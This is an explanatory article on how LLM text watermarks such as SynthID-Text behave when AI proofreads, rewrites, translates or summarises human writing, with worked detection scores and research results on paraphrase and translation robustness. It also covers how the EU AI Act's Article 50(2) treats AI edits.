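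In these experiments, a model edited each finished essay once, whereas students often go back and forth with a model as they write. The models were also small. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, larger models tended to leave weaker marks because they had fewer plausible alternatives for each word. A large commercial model might therefore leave a weaker mark on a proofread essay than Phi-4-mini did.

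Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside Anthropic can measure how often its detector flags human text that Claude has edited. They found few published error rates for such text from any system. A detector's stated false positive rate applies only to text with no watermark, so it doesn't measure how often the detector flags edited text.

### "Same stamp" or little to detect?

In *Mark my words*, an opinion piece in the higher-education magazine QS Insights, Hijazi (2026) imagines someone who writes a thousand-word report and asks Claude to tidy its grammar and style. Hijazi writes that Claude's watermark would then mark the report as produced by AI: "Proofread, translated, summarised or written from scratch: same stamp." The Monash Lens commentary also expects the philosopher's copy-edited paper to carry the same watermark as an article that AI wrote entirely.

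According to Anthropic, when a person asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, only its handful of corrections can carry the watermark, and these "might be too few to register". Whether Claude's involvement is detectable depends on how long the text is and how heavily Claude edited it.

Anthropic is right about whether a mark is likely to appear. A thousand-word report is about 1,300 tokens long. If Claude corrected only the grammar and chose 3% of the tokens, the average score would be about 0.4. Hijazi's example also includes style edits. If those raised the share to 20%, the average score would be about 2.9, which is above some detection thresholds and below others. But Anthropic's explanation could make someone who wrote a long thesis too confident, because Anthropic doesn't explain how small a share of AI wording can be detected when the text is long enough.

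Hijazi is right that if a detector reports only that it found a mark, an examiner gets the same report for a thesis that AI polished and an essay that AI wrote from scratch. Hijazi also acknowledges that the strength of detection varies with length and editing, and argues that no threshold can turn evidence that a model was involved into proof of unauthorised authorship.

The disagreement may come partly from the Anthropic help page that lists the kinds of output that "can carry" a mark. The list is accurate, but it groups translations, in which Claude chooses every word, with proofread texts, in which it chooses very few. Axios similarly grouped formatting a press release with translating it, although formatting alone would change almost none of the words.

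A watermark score rises gradually with the share of AI wording in a text. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) claims that watermark signals tend to be all-or-nothing and so can't express degrees of AI assistance, but that is true only of a yes-or-no report, not of the score behind it. According to the Blopig post, a proofread essay should pass as unmarked, and an essay that Claude was asked to "tighten" should give a partial signal that is hard to interpret. Even the score can't always show how much AI contributed, because a polished essay can score the same as a much shorter text that AI wrote entirely. Google's public detector has a third answer, "uncertain", for scores between two thresholds, and either text could receive it.

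Unlike the examiner, the company that runs the model sees the user's request. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) proposes that companies write watermarking rules in ordinary language, such as "do not watermark low-risk editing", and work out the settings for each rule before deployment. Under that rule, even a very long proofread thesis would carry no watermark. But the company would have to decide which edits count as low-risk, and a student could try to disguise a request for new text as a request for editing. The rule also wouldn't help with heavy rewriting.

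### When the wording is the model's and the argument is the person's

A heavy rewrite usually, but not always, leaves a strong watermark. In one of the rephrasing experiments, a mid-sized model reworded English Wikipedia articles into texts of 400 to 600 tokens. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the median probability of a text scoring so high by chance was 1.5 in 10,000. More than half of the texts would therefore have missed a threshold of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 3 in 100,000. At a temperature of 0.8, which favours the likeliest words, the median probability was about 1.5 in 100.

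Fiction left the model more freedom. In another example from the same experiments, a model rewrote a passage of Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* in which Scrooge refuses to believe in the ghost. Text without a watermark would have only a 1.7 in 100,000 probability of scoring as high as the rewrite, which passed a threshold of 4. Dickens has Scrooge tell the ghost that there is "more of gravy than of grave" about it. The model wrote "more of gristle than of flesh" and lost the pun, but it kept Scrooge's argument from the 1843 original that a slight stomach upset can deceive the senses.

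The student's rewritten essay could be a similar case. She may have worked out for herself why the street should stay closed, found the evidence about the shops and answered the objections, even though Claude chose nine words in ten. A detector score of 11.4 would correctly indicate AI wording, but the argument could still be entirely hers.

An AI rewrite can change a draft's argument, and the strength of the watermark is a poor guide to whether it did. Xie and colleagues asked Phi-4-mini to address gaps in an essay's reasoning while keeping the original wording as far as possible. The model changed the text much less than when they asked it to improve the transitions without adding new content. A student who has a model repair her argument may therefore end up with a fainter watermark than one who only has it improve her transitions.

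## A person's text translated by AI

A historian spends four years in the archives and writes a thesis in German about grain prices in eighteenth-century Saxony. She then has Claude translate all of it into about 75,000 words of English. She chose the sources, the argument and the order of the chapters, but Claude chose almost all of the English wording apart from names and numbers. Translation is the clearest case of AI wording without AI authorship, because it keeps none of the author's original phrases, whereas even a heavily rewritten draft usually keeps some.

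Anthropic says that Claude's translations carry a watermark because Claude chooses every word. Since that reason is only about wording, the watermark can't show who supplied the content.

*Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011) describes a watermark that Google presumably used in Google Translate, and which also could not show whether a person wrote the original text. The researchers were collecting matching web pages in two languages to train translation software. For Tagalog and English, 50.6% of the material came from pages with a built-in translation tool, so the software risked learning from its own mistakes. To make its translations detectable, their system produced 100 candidate translations of each sentence, converted each into zeros and ones with a secret hash function, and favoured candidates with many ones. People had presumably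 written most of the original pages, but this did not matter because the researchers wanted to filter out machine wording.

### How much choice the source text leaves

One sentence in the thesis reads, "Die Getreidepreise stiegen im Winter 1771 stärker als die Löhne." Claude could translate it as "Grain prices rose faster than wages in the winter of 1771" or "In the winter of 1771, grain prices increased more sharply than wages." As a translator, it can't write about bread riots or the weather instead, as it could if it were composing the chapter itself.

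Suppose that after "grain prices" the model gives "rose" a probability of 80%, "increased" 15% and "climbed" 5%. In the first round of SynthID-Text's tournament, the chosen word would match the key about 58% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ten equally likely words. The year would match about 50% of the time, as in unmarked text. Although Claude chooses every word of the translation, many of those words add almost no evidence of a watermark.

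*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* compared how often a green-list watermark was detected in open-ended writing and in translations. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found 92% of the texts in which a model had freely continued a news story, but only 11% of the eight-to-ten-sentence paragraphs that a model had translated from German into English. The two sets came from different models, so the task may not explain the whole gap. A variant that marks only the less predictable words found 10% of the translations.

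A detection rate of 11% corresponds to an average score of about 1.1. If the paragraphs had about 250 tokens each and half the vocabulary was green, about 53.5% of the tokens matched. That is a very faint mark, but the score grows with the length of the text. At the same match rate, the historian's 400-token abstract would score 1.4 on average, and her 100,000-token thesis would score about 22. A translation would need about 3,300 tokens, or 2,500 words, to reach a threshold of 4. Anthropic hasn't published a match rate for Claude's translations, so it could be higher or lower.

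Other experiments produced much stronger watermarks. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) added its watermark to a small translation model and tested it on translations between English and both French and German. The detector reached F1 scores of 98 to 99, where 100 means no missed texts and no false alarms. Watermarking lowered the translations' scores on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human reference translations, by 1.3 points on average and by 3.9 for French to English.

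*Necessary and Sufficient Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found a much larger loss of quality with an ordinary green list, whose translations scored about 30 BLEU points lower than those from the paper's own gentler method. The disagreement may be partly due to the strength of the boost. Boosting green words more makes the watermark easier to detect, but in a translation the boosted word is often a worse one. SynthID-Text keeps the model's original probabilities on average, so its watermark can't be strengthened this way.

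Marking whole sentences may avoid the trade-off. Each next word in a translation may be predictable, but a sentence usually has many acceptable translations. *Semantic Differentiation* proposes SeqMark, which samples 50 likely translations of a sentence and uses a secret rule to divide the range of meanings they cover into accepted and rejected regions. It then draws translations until one falls in an accepted region. SeqMark's detector found all the translated paragraphs at a 1% false positive rate, and the watermark caused almost no change in translation quality. However, the detector has to generate the same samples again, so it needs the model and presumably the German original. An examiner who has the original already has better evidence of how the thesis came about.

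A stronger mark on translations would also make a flag weaker evidence that AI composed a text. In the example of 1,000 essays, the detector was assumed to flag 95% of translations, and AI had composed 17% of the flagged essays. If the detector flagged only 11% of translations and nothing else changed, that share would rise to 31%. If it flagged every translation, the share would be about 16%.

### Three ways to arrive at the same English page

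Anthropic's help page lists translation both as a task that can leave a mark and as a reason a mark may be missing. Claude adds a mark when it translates a text, and a text that Claude wrote can lose its mark when someone else translates it.

| How the English text came about | Source of the content | Source of the English wording | Mark in the English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes in German and Claude translates | Person | Claude | Yes, if the text is long enough |
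| Claude writes in German and a person or an unmarked system translates | Claude | Person or unmarked system | Weak or gone |
| Claude writes in German and Claude translates | Claude | Claude | Yes, as in the first row |

An examiner who takes the watermark as a sign of AI authorship would misjudge the first two rows. The examiner would flag the historian for her own research, but would probably pass someone who had Claude compose a thesis in German and paid a translator.

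The mark disappears in the second row because the detector needs the original tokens. He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, had two models write 200-token English texts with three kinds of watermark, then used GPT-3.5 to translate them into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. The green-list watermark's score changed by an average of 90% to 93% of its original value, mostly by falling. The mark survived no better in French and German than in Chinese and Japanese, even though French and German share many words with English.

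*Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* (Mohamed and Gubri, 2025) repeated the test with Google Translate and 17 languages. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found the green-list mark in 7% of texts translated into Bengali and 29% of those translated into Dutch, with the other languages in between. The remaining signal may come from names, numbers and punctuation that translation leaves unchanged.

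Mohamed and Gubri could recover part of the mark by translating the suspect text again. Their method, STEAM, tries up to 20 languages from a list of 133 and keeps the highest score. When it translates the text back into its original language, many of the original word sequences presumably return. Detection rose to between 46% and 66%. The method also needs a separate chance match rate for each language, because some tokens are so common that they distort the score. In the Tamil texts, one token made up 21.5% of the total.

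A text translated into another language and back keeps more of its watermark than one left in the other language. In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) translated 200-token English texts from a small model into French, Italian, Chinese or Japanese and then back into English. Detection of the SynthID-Text watermark fell from 100% to between 68% and 76%. Even these lower rates overstate the detector's performance, because its threshold also flagged 3% to 23% of the unwatermarked texts.

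*Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) ties its watermark to a text's meaning to make it more durable. A marked text outscored an unmarked one 99% of the time before translation and 83% of the time after translation into Chinese and back. Such a watermark might one day let a detector trace AI-composed content through a translation. SynthID-Text, on which Claude's watermark is based, is not tied to meaning.

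### What a flag on the thesis supports

If a university's detector flags the historian's thesis, the examiner can truthfully say that Claude very probably chose much of the English wording. The flag doesn't show that Claude chose the sources, read the price records or worked out the argument. It also doesn't show that the thesis is a translation.

*Why "100% AI-Generated" Is a Verdict, Not a Fact*, an essay on a Springer Nature site for researchers, describes a similar case. A language model translated an unnamed doctoral candidate's thesis into English, and a detection system then flagged it with "extremely high confidence". The essay calls such a translation "by mathematical definition, indistinguishable from fully automated generation".

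That is slightly too strong, because a translation tends to have fewer matches per thousand words than free composition. If 60% of tokens match when Claude composes freely, a 100,000-token thesis written that way would score about 63, far above the translation's 22. But a thesis would also score about 22 if Claude had freely composed 35% of it and the historian had written the rest in English. A dry thesis composed entirely by Claude would score the same if its match rate were as low as the translation's. A low score for the length is therefore compatible with the historian's account but can't confirm it.

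The German draft is more useful. If Claude composed the thesis in German before translating it, the German text should have its own mark, which the examiner can check for with the detector. Finding no mark would count in the historian's favour, though it wouldn't rule out another company's model or heavy editing. It might also count for less than it would in English. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* reports that when a model reworded Wikipedia articles in Spanish, French and Russian, a strong mark caused more loss of meaning than it did in English. The paper suggests that models trained mostly on English leave less room for a watermark in other languages, but adds that its measure of meaning may work better in English.

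If the German draft no longer exists, an examiner could try Mohamed and Gubri's approach and translate the thesis back into German. Nobody appears to have tested this on a text that gained a second mark in translation. The examiner would also have to avoid translating with Claude, because it would put a new mark in the German.

### The comparison with human translators

Edith Grossman wrote the English wording of her 2003 translation of *Don Quixote*, but Cervantes is still the author of the novel. Copyright law makes the same distinction. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, protects translations as original works without reducing the rights of the original author. Under US law, a translator's copyright covers only what the translator added.

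By that standard, the historian is the author of her thesis whether Grossman or Claude translates it. The essay on the Springer Nature site reaches the same conclusion, since it bases authorship on who contributed the research questions, methods, interpretation and conclusions. It also says AI companies consider a text a machine product if a model chose every word. Anthropic, at least, argues that the model chose every word but not that this makes the text a machine product, since it says the watermark has no bearing on authorship.

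The comparison is less helpful for interpreting a watermark. The title page of Grossman's *Don Quixote* names Cervantes as the author and Grossman as the translator, so a reader knows that a Spanish original exists. A watermark is more like Grossman's name with no indication of whether she wrote or translated the book. A reader who knew she was a professional translator might guess that she had translated it, but Claude both writes and translates for millions of people, so its watermark doesn't support the same guess.

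A human translator can also explain a choice of word, answer for a mistake and own a copyright, which US law grants only to human authors. When Claude translates, the historian has to answer for the English text herself.

A translator's choices can alter the argument. The German sentence "Die Ernte dürfte schlecht gewesen sein" means that the harvest was probably poor. "The harvest may have been poor" would weaken the claim, and "must have been poor" would strengthen it. The essay counts AI translation as the author's own work partly because the author checks each sentence and decides the final wording. If the historian's English is too weak for that, her thesis may contain claims that she neither made nor approved, yet the watermark would be the same as if she had checked every sentence.

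In some kinds of writing, the wording is a large part of the work. A student in a translation course who hands in Claude's English version of a German story has not done the work the course assesses, even though a human wrote the story. The same is true of a student who drafts an English composition exam in German and has Claude translate it. In such cases, an examiner only needs to know who chose the English words, and a detected watermark is direct evidence of that.

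## An AI draft changed afterwards

A second student has to write about the same main street. She has a watermarking model write a complete essay of 1,000 tokens, then revises it. Unlike the first student, who supplied the argument and let a model choose the words, she keeps the model's argument and rewords parts of it. The watermark usually becomes fainter as she revises more of the text.

### What one changed word does to the score

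The model wrote "The closure has brought more people to the street", and the student changes "brought" to "drawn". She chose "drawn" without using the key, so it will match only by chance. The next four words also stop providing evidence, although she left them alone. When the model chose "more", the system computed the seed from the key and the four preceding tokens (counting each word as one token), including "brought". The detector finds "drawn" there instead, so it computes a different seed and looks up unrelated random numbers. The same happens at "people", "to" and "the". The four tokens before "street" are unchanged, so a match there counts as evidence again.

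Changing one word removes the watermark evidence from five tokens if the seed uses the four preceding tokens, and from two if it uses only one. Anthropic says Claude's watermark uses the key and "a few words that come before", but doesn't say how many.

The effect of edits on the score depends on how they are spread through the text. If the student swaps 50 scattered words for synonyms, a token still counts as evidence only if she changed neither it nor any of the four before it, which is true of about 77% of tokens (0.95 to the fifth power). At the 70% match rate of the earlier examples, the expected score falls from 12.6 to 9.8. If she instead replaces a 50-token passage with one of her own, only 54 tokens stop counting as evidence (the 50 new ones and the four after them), and the score falls to 12.0. The drop in the score is a poor guide to what she contributed, because the synonyms add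 nothing to the argument, while the new passage may contain the only idea in the essay that is hers.

The Monash Lens commentary suggests that someone could add only "a few synonyms" to an AI text and still pass the test. In an essay of this length, a few synonyms would hardly matter, because changing ten words would remove the evidence from at most 50 tokens and leave the score at about 12. The commentary is closer to the truth about short texts with many changes, such as the 400-token texts in which OpenAI replaced a quarter of the words.

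Many people ask a model to revise an AI draft. If the student uses the model that wrote the draft, the words it adds carry its watermark, and most of the words it copies keep theirs because they follow the same tokens as before. If she has another company's model proofread the essay, the original watermark survives for the same reason wherever that model leaves the text unchanged. If the other model rewrites everything, its own watermark may replace the original, so an essay that Claude composed could carry only Google's watermark.

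### Rewriting by people and by other models

In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues asked 14 graduate students with writing experience to reword watermarked texts to remove the watermark while keeping the length and meaning. The texts were answers by Vicuna, an early open chatbot, to questions from a Reddit forum. The most successful students could win one of three $100 gift certificates. The detector was set so that it should wrongly flag only one unmarked text in 100,000. At that setting, it detected the watermark in the reworded text after about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words.

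It takes only a small surplus of green tokens to produce that result. If the share of green tokens exceeds the chance rate g by a proportion ε, a text reaches a score of z after about

T = z² · (1 − g) / (ε² · g)

tokens. In this experiment a quarter of the vocabulary was green, and a false positive rate of one in 100,000 corresponds to a score of about 4.3. Reaching it in 800 tokens takes a green share of about 31.5% instead of 25%. With a share of 27.5%, the text would have to be about 5,500 tokens long. The figure of 800 is also an average, so some of the writers may have needed much more text before the detector caught them.

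The watermark survived because people who reword a text still reuse names, set phrases and other fragments of the original. This version of the green list took its seed from only the preceding token, so any two neighbouring tokens that a writer kept together preserved some evidence. The result doesn't carry over directly to SynthID-Text as Google described it, because that uses a four-token seed and a writer would have to keep five tokens in a row.

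Kirchenbauer and colleagues also had two models reword the marked texts: GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT, and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. The AUC was nearly 1 before the rewording. Afterwards it stayed above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts of 600, although GPT-3.5 tended to shorten the longer texts to about 300.

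A detector can have a high AUC and still miss many marked texts. *ByteMark* (2026), a watermarking paper, deleted 15% of the words in marked texts, or inserted 15% extra tokens at random, and found that the AUC stayed above 0.95 for both SynthID-Text and the green list. It warns that this does not guarantee many detections at a threshold set on unedited text. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 would find only half the marked texts at a 1% false positive rate.

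Han and colleagues ran similar tests on SynthID-Text, using 200 marked passages of 200 tokens from a small model and 200 unmarked ones.

| Change to the marked text | Marked texts flagged | Unmarked texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Synonyms for up to 30% of words | 98% | 0.5% |
| Synonyms for up to 50% of words | 91% | 3.5% |
| Synonyms for up to 70% of words | 82% | 3.5% |
| Light paraphrase by Dipper | 91.5% | 16% |
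| Light paraphrase with some reordering | 89.5% | 23% |
| Placed inside ten times as much human text | 99.5% | 53% |

The detection rates after synonym replacement look too high. If 70% of the words had really changed, a watermark with a four-token seed would have left evidence in fewer than one token in 400, too little to explain how the detector identified 82% of the texts. The procedure probably changed far fewer words. It stopped early when it ran out of words to replace, and the language model, which filled each gap with the most likely word, may often have put the original back.

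The paraphrasing results also look better than they are because Han and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced hits and errors for each kind of change. After paraphrasing, that threshold produced many false positives. At a false positive rate of 16%, the university with 1,000 essays would wrongly flag 112 of the 700 students who worked alone. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer of them but miss more of the paraphrased texts.

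The last row covers human additions. A student who surrounds a marked passage with her own writing leaves the passage's watermark intact but lowers the score of the whole text. By the formula for mixed texts, 200 marked tokens would score 5.7 on their own and 1.7 inside a text of 2,200 tokens. The detector did even worse in the experiment than this suggests, with an AUC of 0.62, where guessing would give 0.5.

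In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed the false positive rate at 1%, which makes their results easier to interpret, and scored the first 300 tokens of each text. The detector still found the SynthID-Text mark in 85% to 91% of the texts after Dipper had paraphrased them more heavily than in Han's tests. However, their version used one preceding token for the seed, which makes the mark more likely to survive changes to the text than it would be with four. How well Claude's own mark survives paraphrasing is unknown outside Anthropic.

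### A test designed for edited text

Most detectors add up the evidence from every token, and in a heavily revised draft most of the total is noise. Li and colleagues designed a test for such drafts when the original text carried Aaronson's watermark. In unmarked text, the tokens' pseudorandom numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 1% should be above 0.99 and about 5% above 0.95. The test compares the actual and expected shares at every cut-off and takes the largest discrepancy. It leaves out the few most extreme values, which could otherwise decide the result alone.

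Suppose a student has revised a 400-token text so thoroughly that the only remaining sign of the watermark is that 14 tokens have a u above 0.99, where chance would give four. In the usual sum of −log(1 − u), the ten extra tokens add about 46 to a total whose standard deviation under chance is about 20. That surplus of 2.3 standard deviations is too small for a confident finding. If we count only the tokens above 0.99, the surplus is five standard deviations. The new test tries many cut-offs, and one of them may look unusual by luck, so it requires stronger evidence than a test with a single cut-off. It can still detect a watermark that the sum misses.

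The usual detectors can depend heavily on a few tokens. Swapping 5% of the tokens for synonyms cut the detection rate for 400-token texts to 64.7%. When Li and colleagues used the key to find and replace the 5% that gave the strongest evidence of a watermark, the rate fell to 30.2%.

The new test helps most when the model had little freedom in choosing words. At a temperature of 0.1, the older methods missed about 60% of unedited 400-token texts, while the best version of the new test missed about 30%. At 0.7 the new test had no advantage, and on edited texts it missed slightly more than Aaronson's original score did.

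Li and colleagues also measured how much editing a watermark can withstand. They had a small model write poems in the style of 100 well-known ones, then replaced tokens at random until detection failed. On average, Aaronson's score failed after they had replaced 38.6% of the tokens, and the best version of the new test failed after 38.9%. When they inserted random tokens instead, the limits were 41.7% and 43.1%. Random replacements would ruin a poem, so these limits don't show how much sensible revision a watermark can withstand.

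Li and colleagues say that a positive result from the new test means the text is at least partly AI-generated. A detector this sensitive would flag some essays in which a person has rewritten much of the model's prose. It would catch more people who disguise an AI draft, but the flagged texts would also vary more in how much a person contributed.

### When a person has replaced every word

Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely, but that replacing every word will. It adds that in that case "it's arguable whether the text can any longer be described as AI-generated."

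If a student rewrites each sentence of a model's essay in her own words, she has chosen all the wording, so strictly speaking the AI is no longer the author. In an English composition course, she may have done much of the work the teacher wanted to see.

But the model may still have produced the conclusion that the street should stay closed, the evidence about the shops, the response to the traders' likely objection and the order of the points. If the course assesses reasoning, rewording all this doesn't make it the student's work. *Triospect* (2026), a paper on detecting AI text without watermarks, separates a text's content from its expression. It still counts a text as AI-generated when a model planned the content and a person supplied the style.

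Anthropic's remark also does not address who replaces the words. If another company's model replaces them, the essay contains none of Claude's wording and may have lost Claude's watermark, but it is still just as AI-generated.

The question is difficult partly because nobody has settled what "AI-generated" means. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, found no consistent definition in the research on detection. One survey they cite includes any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". They point out that the theoretical difference between human and AI text lies in how it was produced, but a detector has only the finished text. Anthropic's remark makes sense if the label describes the words on the page, but if it describes how the text was produced, the label still applies after the words are replaced.

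Amazon KDP, Amazon's self-publishing service, bases its disclosure rule on how a text was first created. Authors must tell Amazon about text that an AI tool created, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards", but not about AI tools that only edited or refined text they had created themselves. A watermark detector can give the opposite result in both cases. It may find nothing in an AI draft that an author has thoroughly rewritten, although she has to disclose it. If she wrote the draft herself and had a model heavily polish it, the detector may find a clear mark even though she has nothing to disclose.

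A student can even take all her ideas from a model and still write an essay with no watermark. Suppose she asks Claude for a thesis, five supporting points and the best objection, then writes the essay herself from that outline. The outline may carry a watermark, but the essay will not, apart from any phrases she copies. A negative result from a detector would then be correct, although she may have contributed less to the argument than the student whose own reasoning Claude rewrote, and whose essay scored 11.4.

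Researchers have tried to detect AI-generated content separately from its wording. *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) describes two ways to do this: reducing a text to a short outline of its main ideas, or restating its content in simple language to remove the style. Restating worked better for detection because the outline lost too much detail. But without a watermark key to check, such a detector can only judge whether the ideas resemble those that models tend to produce. It could wrongly flag a student who came up with an obvious argument herself.

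### When the mark outlives the meaning

A light edit can reverse what a text says while barely lowering its watermark score. Suppose Claude writes a health leaflet of 400 tokens that includes the sentence "The tablets are safe during pregnancy." Someone inserts "not" before "safe". The new word carries no watermark evidence and disrupts the match of the next four tokens. At a match rate of 70%, the leaflet's expected score falls from 8.0 to 7.9. If the person instead added a 20-token sentence contradicting the rest of the leaflet, the expected score would still be 7.7.

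The detector would be right to report a mark in either version, because Claude chose nearly all the words. But anyone who cited the mark as proof that Claude had called the tablets unsafe would be wrong. If Claude had instead written "not safe" and an editor had deleted the "not", the mark would make the dangerous error look like Claude's.

Feng and colleagues ask separately whether a text came from the watermarked model and whether it is still exactly what the model wrote. A single score tends to blur these two questions. To test the second, they had another model reverse the sentiment of watermarked texts while changing only 5% to 30% of the words. They tried to detect the altered texts by their lower SynthID-Text scores, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unaltered ones. This caught between 4% and 13% of the altered texts, depending on the model and the type of text.

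A more durable watermark is more likely to make people's changes to an AI draft look like the model's work, though a less durable one can miss revised AI drafts altogether. Under the EU code that Anthropic signed, a mark should survive ordinary handling, including paraphrasing and translation, according to Search Engine Journal. People can also forge marks deliberately, though *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) notes that the line between editing and forgery is hard to draw when the forger starts from marked text.

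Feng and colleagues propose putting two marks into every token. The seed for one uses a single preceding token, so the mark survives most edits. The seed for the other uses all the preceding text, so changing one word breaks the mark from that point on. If the detector finds both marks, it reports the text as intact, and if it finds only the durable one, it reports tampering. The method detected tampering in between 95.7% and 100% of the texts with reversed sentiment, again with false alarms on 1% of the untouched ones.

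A reader can't tell from a report of tampering whether the change mattered, because correcting a spelling mistake near the beginning would break the fragile mark just as inserting "not" would. An accurate quotation from the middle of a document would also break it, because the earlier text would be missing. A change in the last few words would leave most of the mark intact.

*Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (Xie, Siddeek and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark meant to show where a text has been changed. The method divides the vocabulary into groups and has the model favour them in a fixed, repeating order. In the simplest version, tokens from two groups alternate, and a break in the alternation suggests an edit nearby. The researchers tested the method on edits of one to six tokens, with a threshold that allowed false alarms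 at 10% of unedited positions. It detected longer edits more reliably than edits of one or two tokens, such as adding or removing a "not".

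## The EU rule on which AI edits must be marked

Suppose someone asks Claude to proofread the health leaflet, and Claude adds the "not" to the sentence about pregnancy. EU law probably requires a mark on the result, because the edit changes what the leaflet means, but one word is far too little text for a detector to find a watermark in. If Claude translates the whole leaflet into French, the law requires no mark, although Claude chooses every word and may leave a clear watermark.

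Both results follow from Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own names. They must mark the text, images, audio and video their systems produce in a way that software can read, and must make it possible to detect this output as "artificially generated or manipulated". The European Commission explains how it interprets these words in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

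### "Generated or manipulated"

An AI system generates content when it produces new material, for example from a prompt, and manipulates content when it alters existing material. The European Commission adds that a text mixing human and AI writing also counts. An essay that Claude composed and a student's essay that Claude rewrote can therefore belong to the same legal category. A detector's report of "AI-generated or manipulated" satisfies the legal wording without specifying which happened.

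The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) writes that the rules should, in theory, help people understand which content has been "touched by AI". That phrase is close to AI involvement, but it is slightly too broad because it covers texts in which AI only corrected the commas, and those need no mark. The legal category doesn't match AI wording, because it leaves out translations. It is much wider than AI authorship, because it includes drafts that people wrote.

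Recital 133, part of the Act's introduction, describes the output as "generated or manipulated by an AI system and not a human". This fits a mixed text if "not a human" refers to whoever did the generating or manipulating. In the earlier example, the student wrote the draft and Claude, not a human, rewrote it. Read alone, the phrase suggests that a mark rules out a human author, but a recital only helps to explain the articles and can't override them.

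The Commission also states that the duty focuses on how content came about and its artificial origin, "not on who created the content". This statement comes from a passage on data protection, where the Commission tells providers not to process information about the creator in order to mark or detect content. The statement therefore doesn't settle who counts as the author of a text, but it confirms that the mark isn't meant to identify the author.

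### Edits that need no mark

Article 50(2) has two exceptions for editing, and a third for systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. The first covers AI that assists with standard editing, which means preparing existing content for publication or distribution. Small edits to improve grammar, readability or format qualify, but generating new content and making material changes that affect the meaning, style or intent do not.

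The second exception covers AI that does not substantially alter the input or its meaning ("the semantics thereof"). The European Commission wants a case-by-case assessment of whether an alteration is substantial. It also applies the exceptions to individual outputs, so a text needs no mark if a chatbot makes only minor alterations to it, even though the same chatbot can write whole essays.

The Commission's examples of exempt edits include spellchecking, grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and "AI-generated translations of text". Its examples of edits that must be marked include summaries, as well as paraphrasing or rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction.

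The wording leaves some rewrites in doubt. In the student's essay about the main street, the model completely reworded her sentence about the shops, changing its style and structure but keeping her claim. Under the general definition, a material change to meaning, style *or* intent goes beyond standard editing, so the rewrite needs a mark. The example, however, mentions changes to style, structure *and* meaning. This rewrite arguably changes only the first two, so it may not need a mark under that reading, but a cautious provider would add one.

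Translation is hard to reconcile with this treatment of style. It replaces every word of the input, so it fits the second exception only if preserving the meaning is enough, and in that case a faithful rewrite in the same language should be exempt too. The Commission avoids this result by counting style as a factor, but it doesn't explain why a new style should matter more than a new language.

A translation can also get the meaning wrong. If Claude turns the historian's "the harvest was probably poor" into "the harvest must have been poor", it strengthens her claim. Since the Commission asks whether changes affect the meaning, a translation with enough such errors might lose its exemption.

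### Meaning and word choice

The table shows the legal duty and the expected strength of the watermark for the student's 1,000-token essay. As before, the shares of AI-chosen tokens are invented, and the scores come from the formula for mixed texts.

| What the model does | Does the law require a mark? | Share chosen by AI | Score at 70% match rate | Score at 60% match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
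| Corrects the grammar | No | 3% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Polishes the style | No, if the changes are minor | 20% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Rewrites the essay | Yes, if style, structure and meaning change; otherwise unclear | 90% | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| Summarises it in 150 tokens | Yes | 80% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Translates it | No | 100% | 12.6 | 6.3 |

The translation has the highest expected score, even though it does not need a mark. The summary does need one, but its expected score is below a threshold of 4. The mismatch arises because the legal test compares the meaning of the output with that of the input, while the score depends only on how many words the model chose and how freely it chose them.

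The translation's scores are probably too high. A match rate of 53.5% fits the German-to-English experiment. At that rate, the translated essay would score only 2.2, but a text as long as the historian's thesis would still carry a clear mark.

In the classroom experiments by Xie and colleagues, the detector also flagged most of the essays that a model had substantially changed to improve readability and clarity. The Commission lists better readability as an aim of standard editing, so a provider could argue that some of these edits were exempt from marking. That argument would be weaker where the model had also changed the student's style.

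The Commission places source code outside Article 50(2). Code would usually carry only a weak watermark anyway, because it rarely leaves a model much choice about which token to write next.

### Why the watermark does not follow the exceptions

A model applies its watermark while choosing words. Whether the text is exempt from marking depends on how it compares with the input, which nobody can check until the model has finished.

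A provider could try to classify each request and switch off the watermark for grammar corrections and translations. That works for "translate this into English" but not for "make this better", because the model might only add commas or might add a new argument. Some requests combine two tasks, such as translating a report and shortening it by half. A model may also do more than the user asked, as Phi-4-mini apparently did when it was supposed to correct only grammar.

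A provider could also let the model finish, compare its output with the input, and add a watermark only if the changes are substantial. The Commission allows providers to mark content after generation. But for text, this usually means having a model reword the finished version, which costs more and may change the text's meaning. It also delays the answer, whereas most chatbots display each word as they write it.

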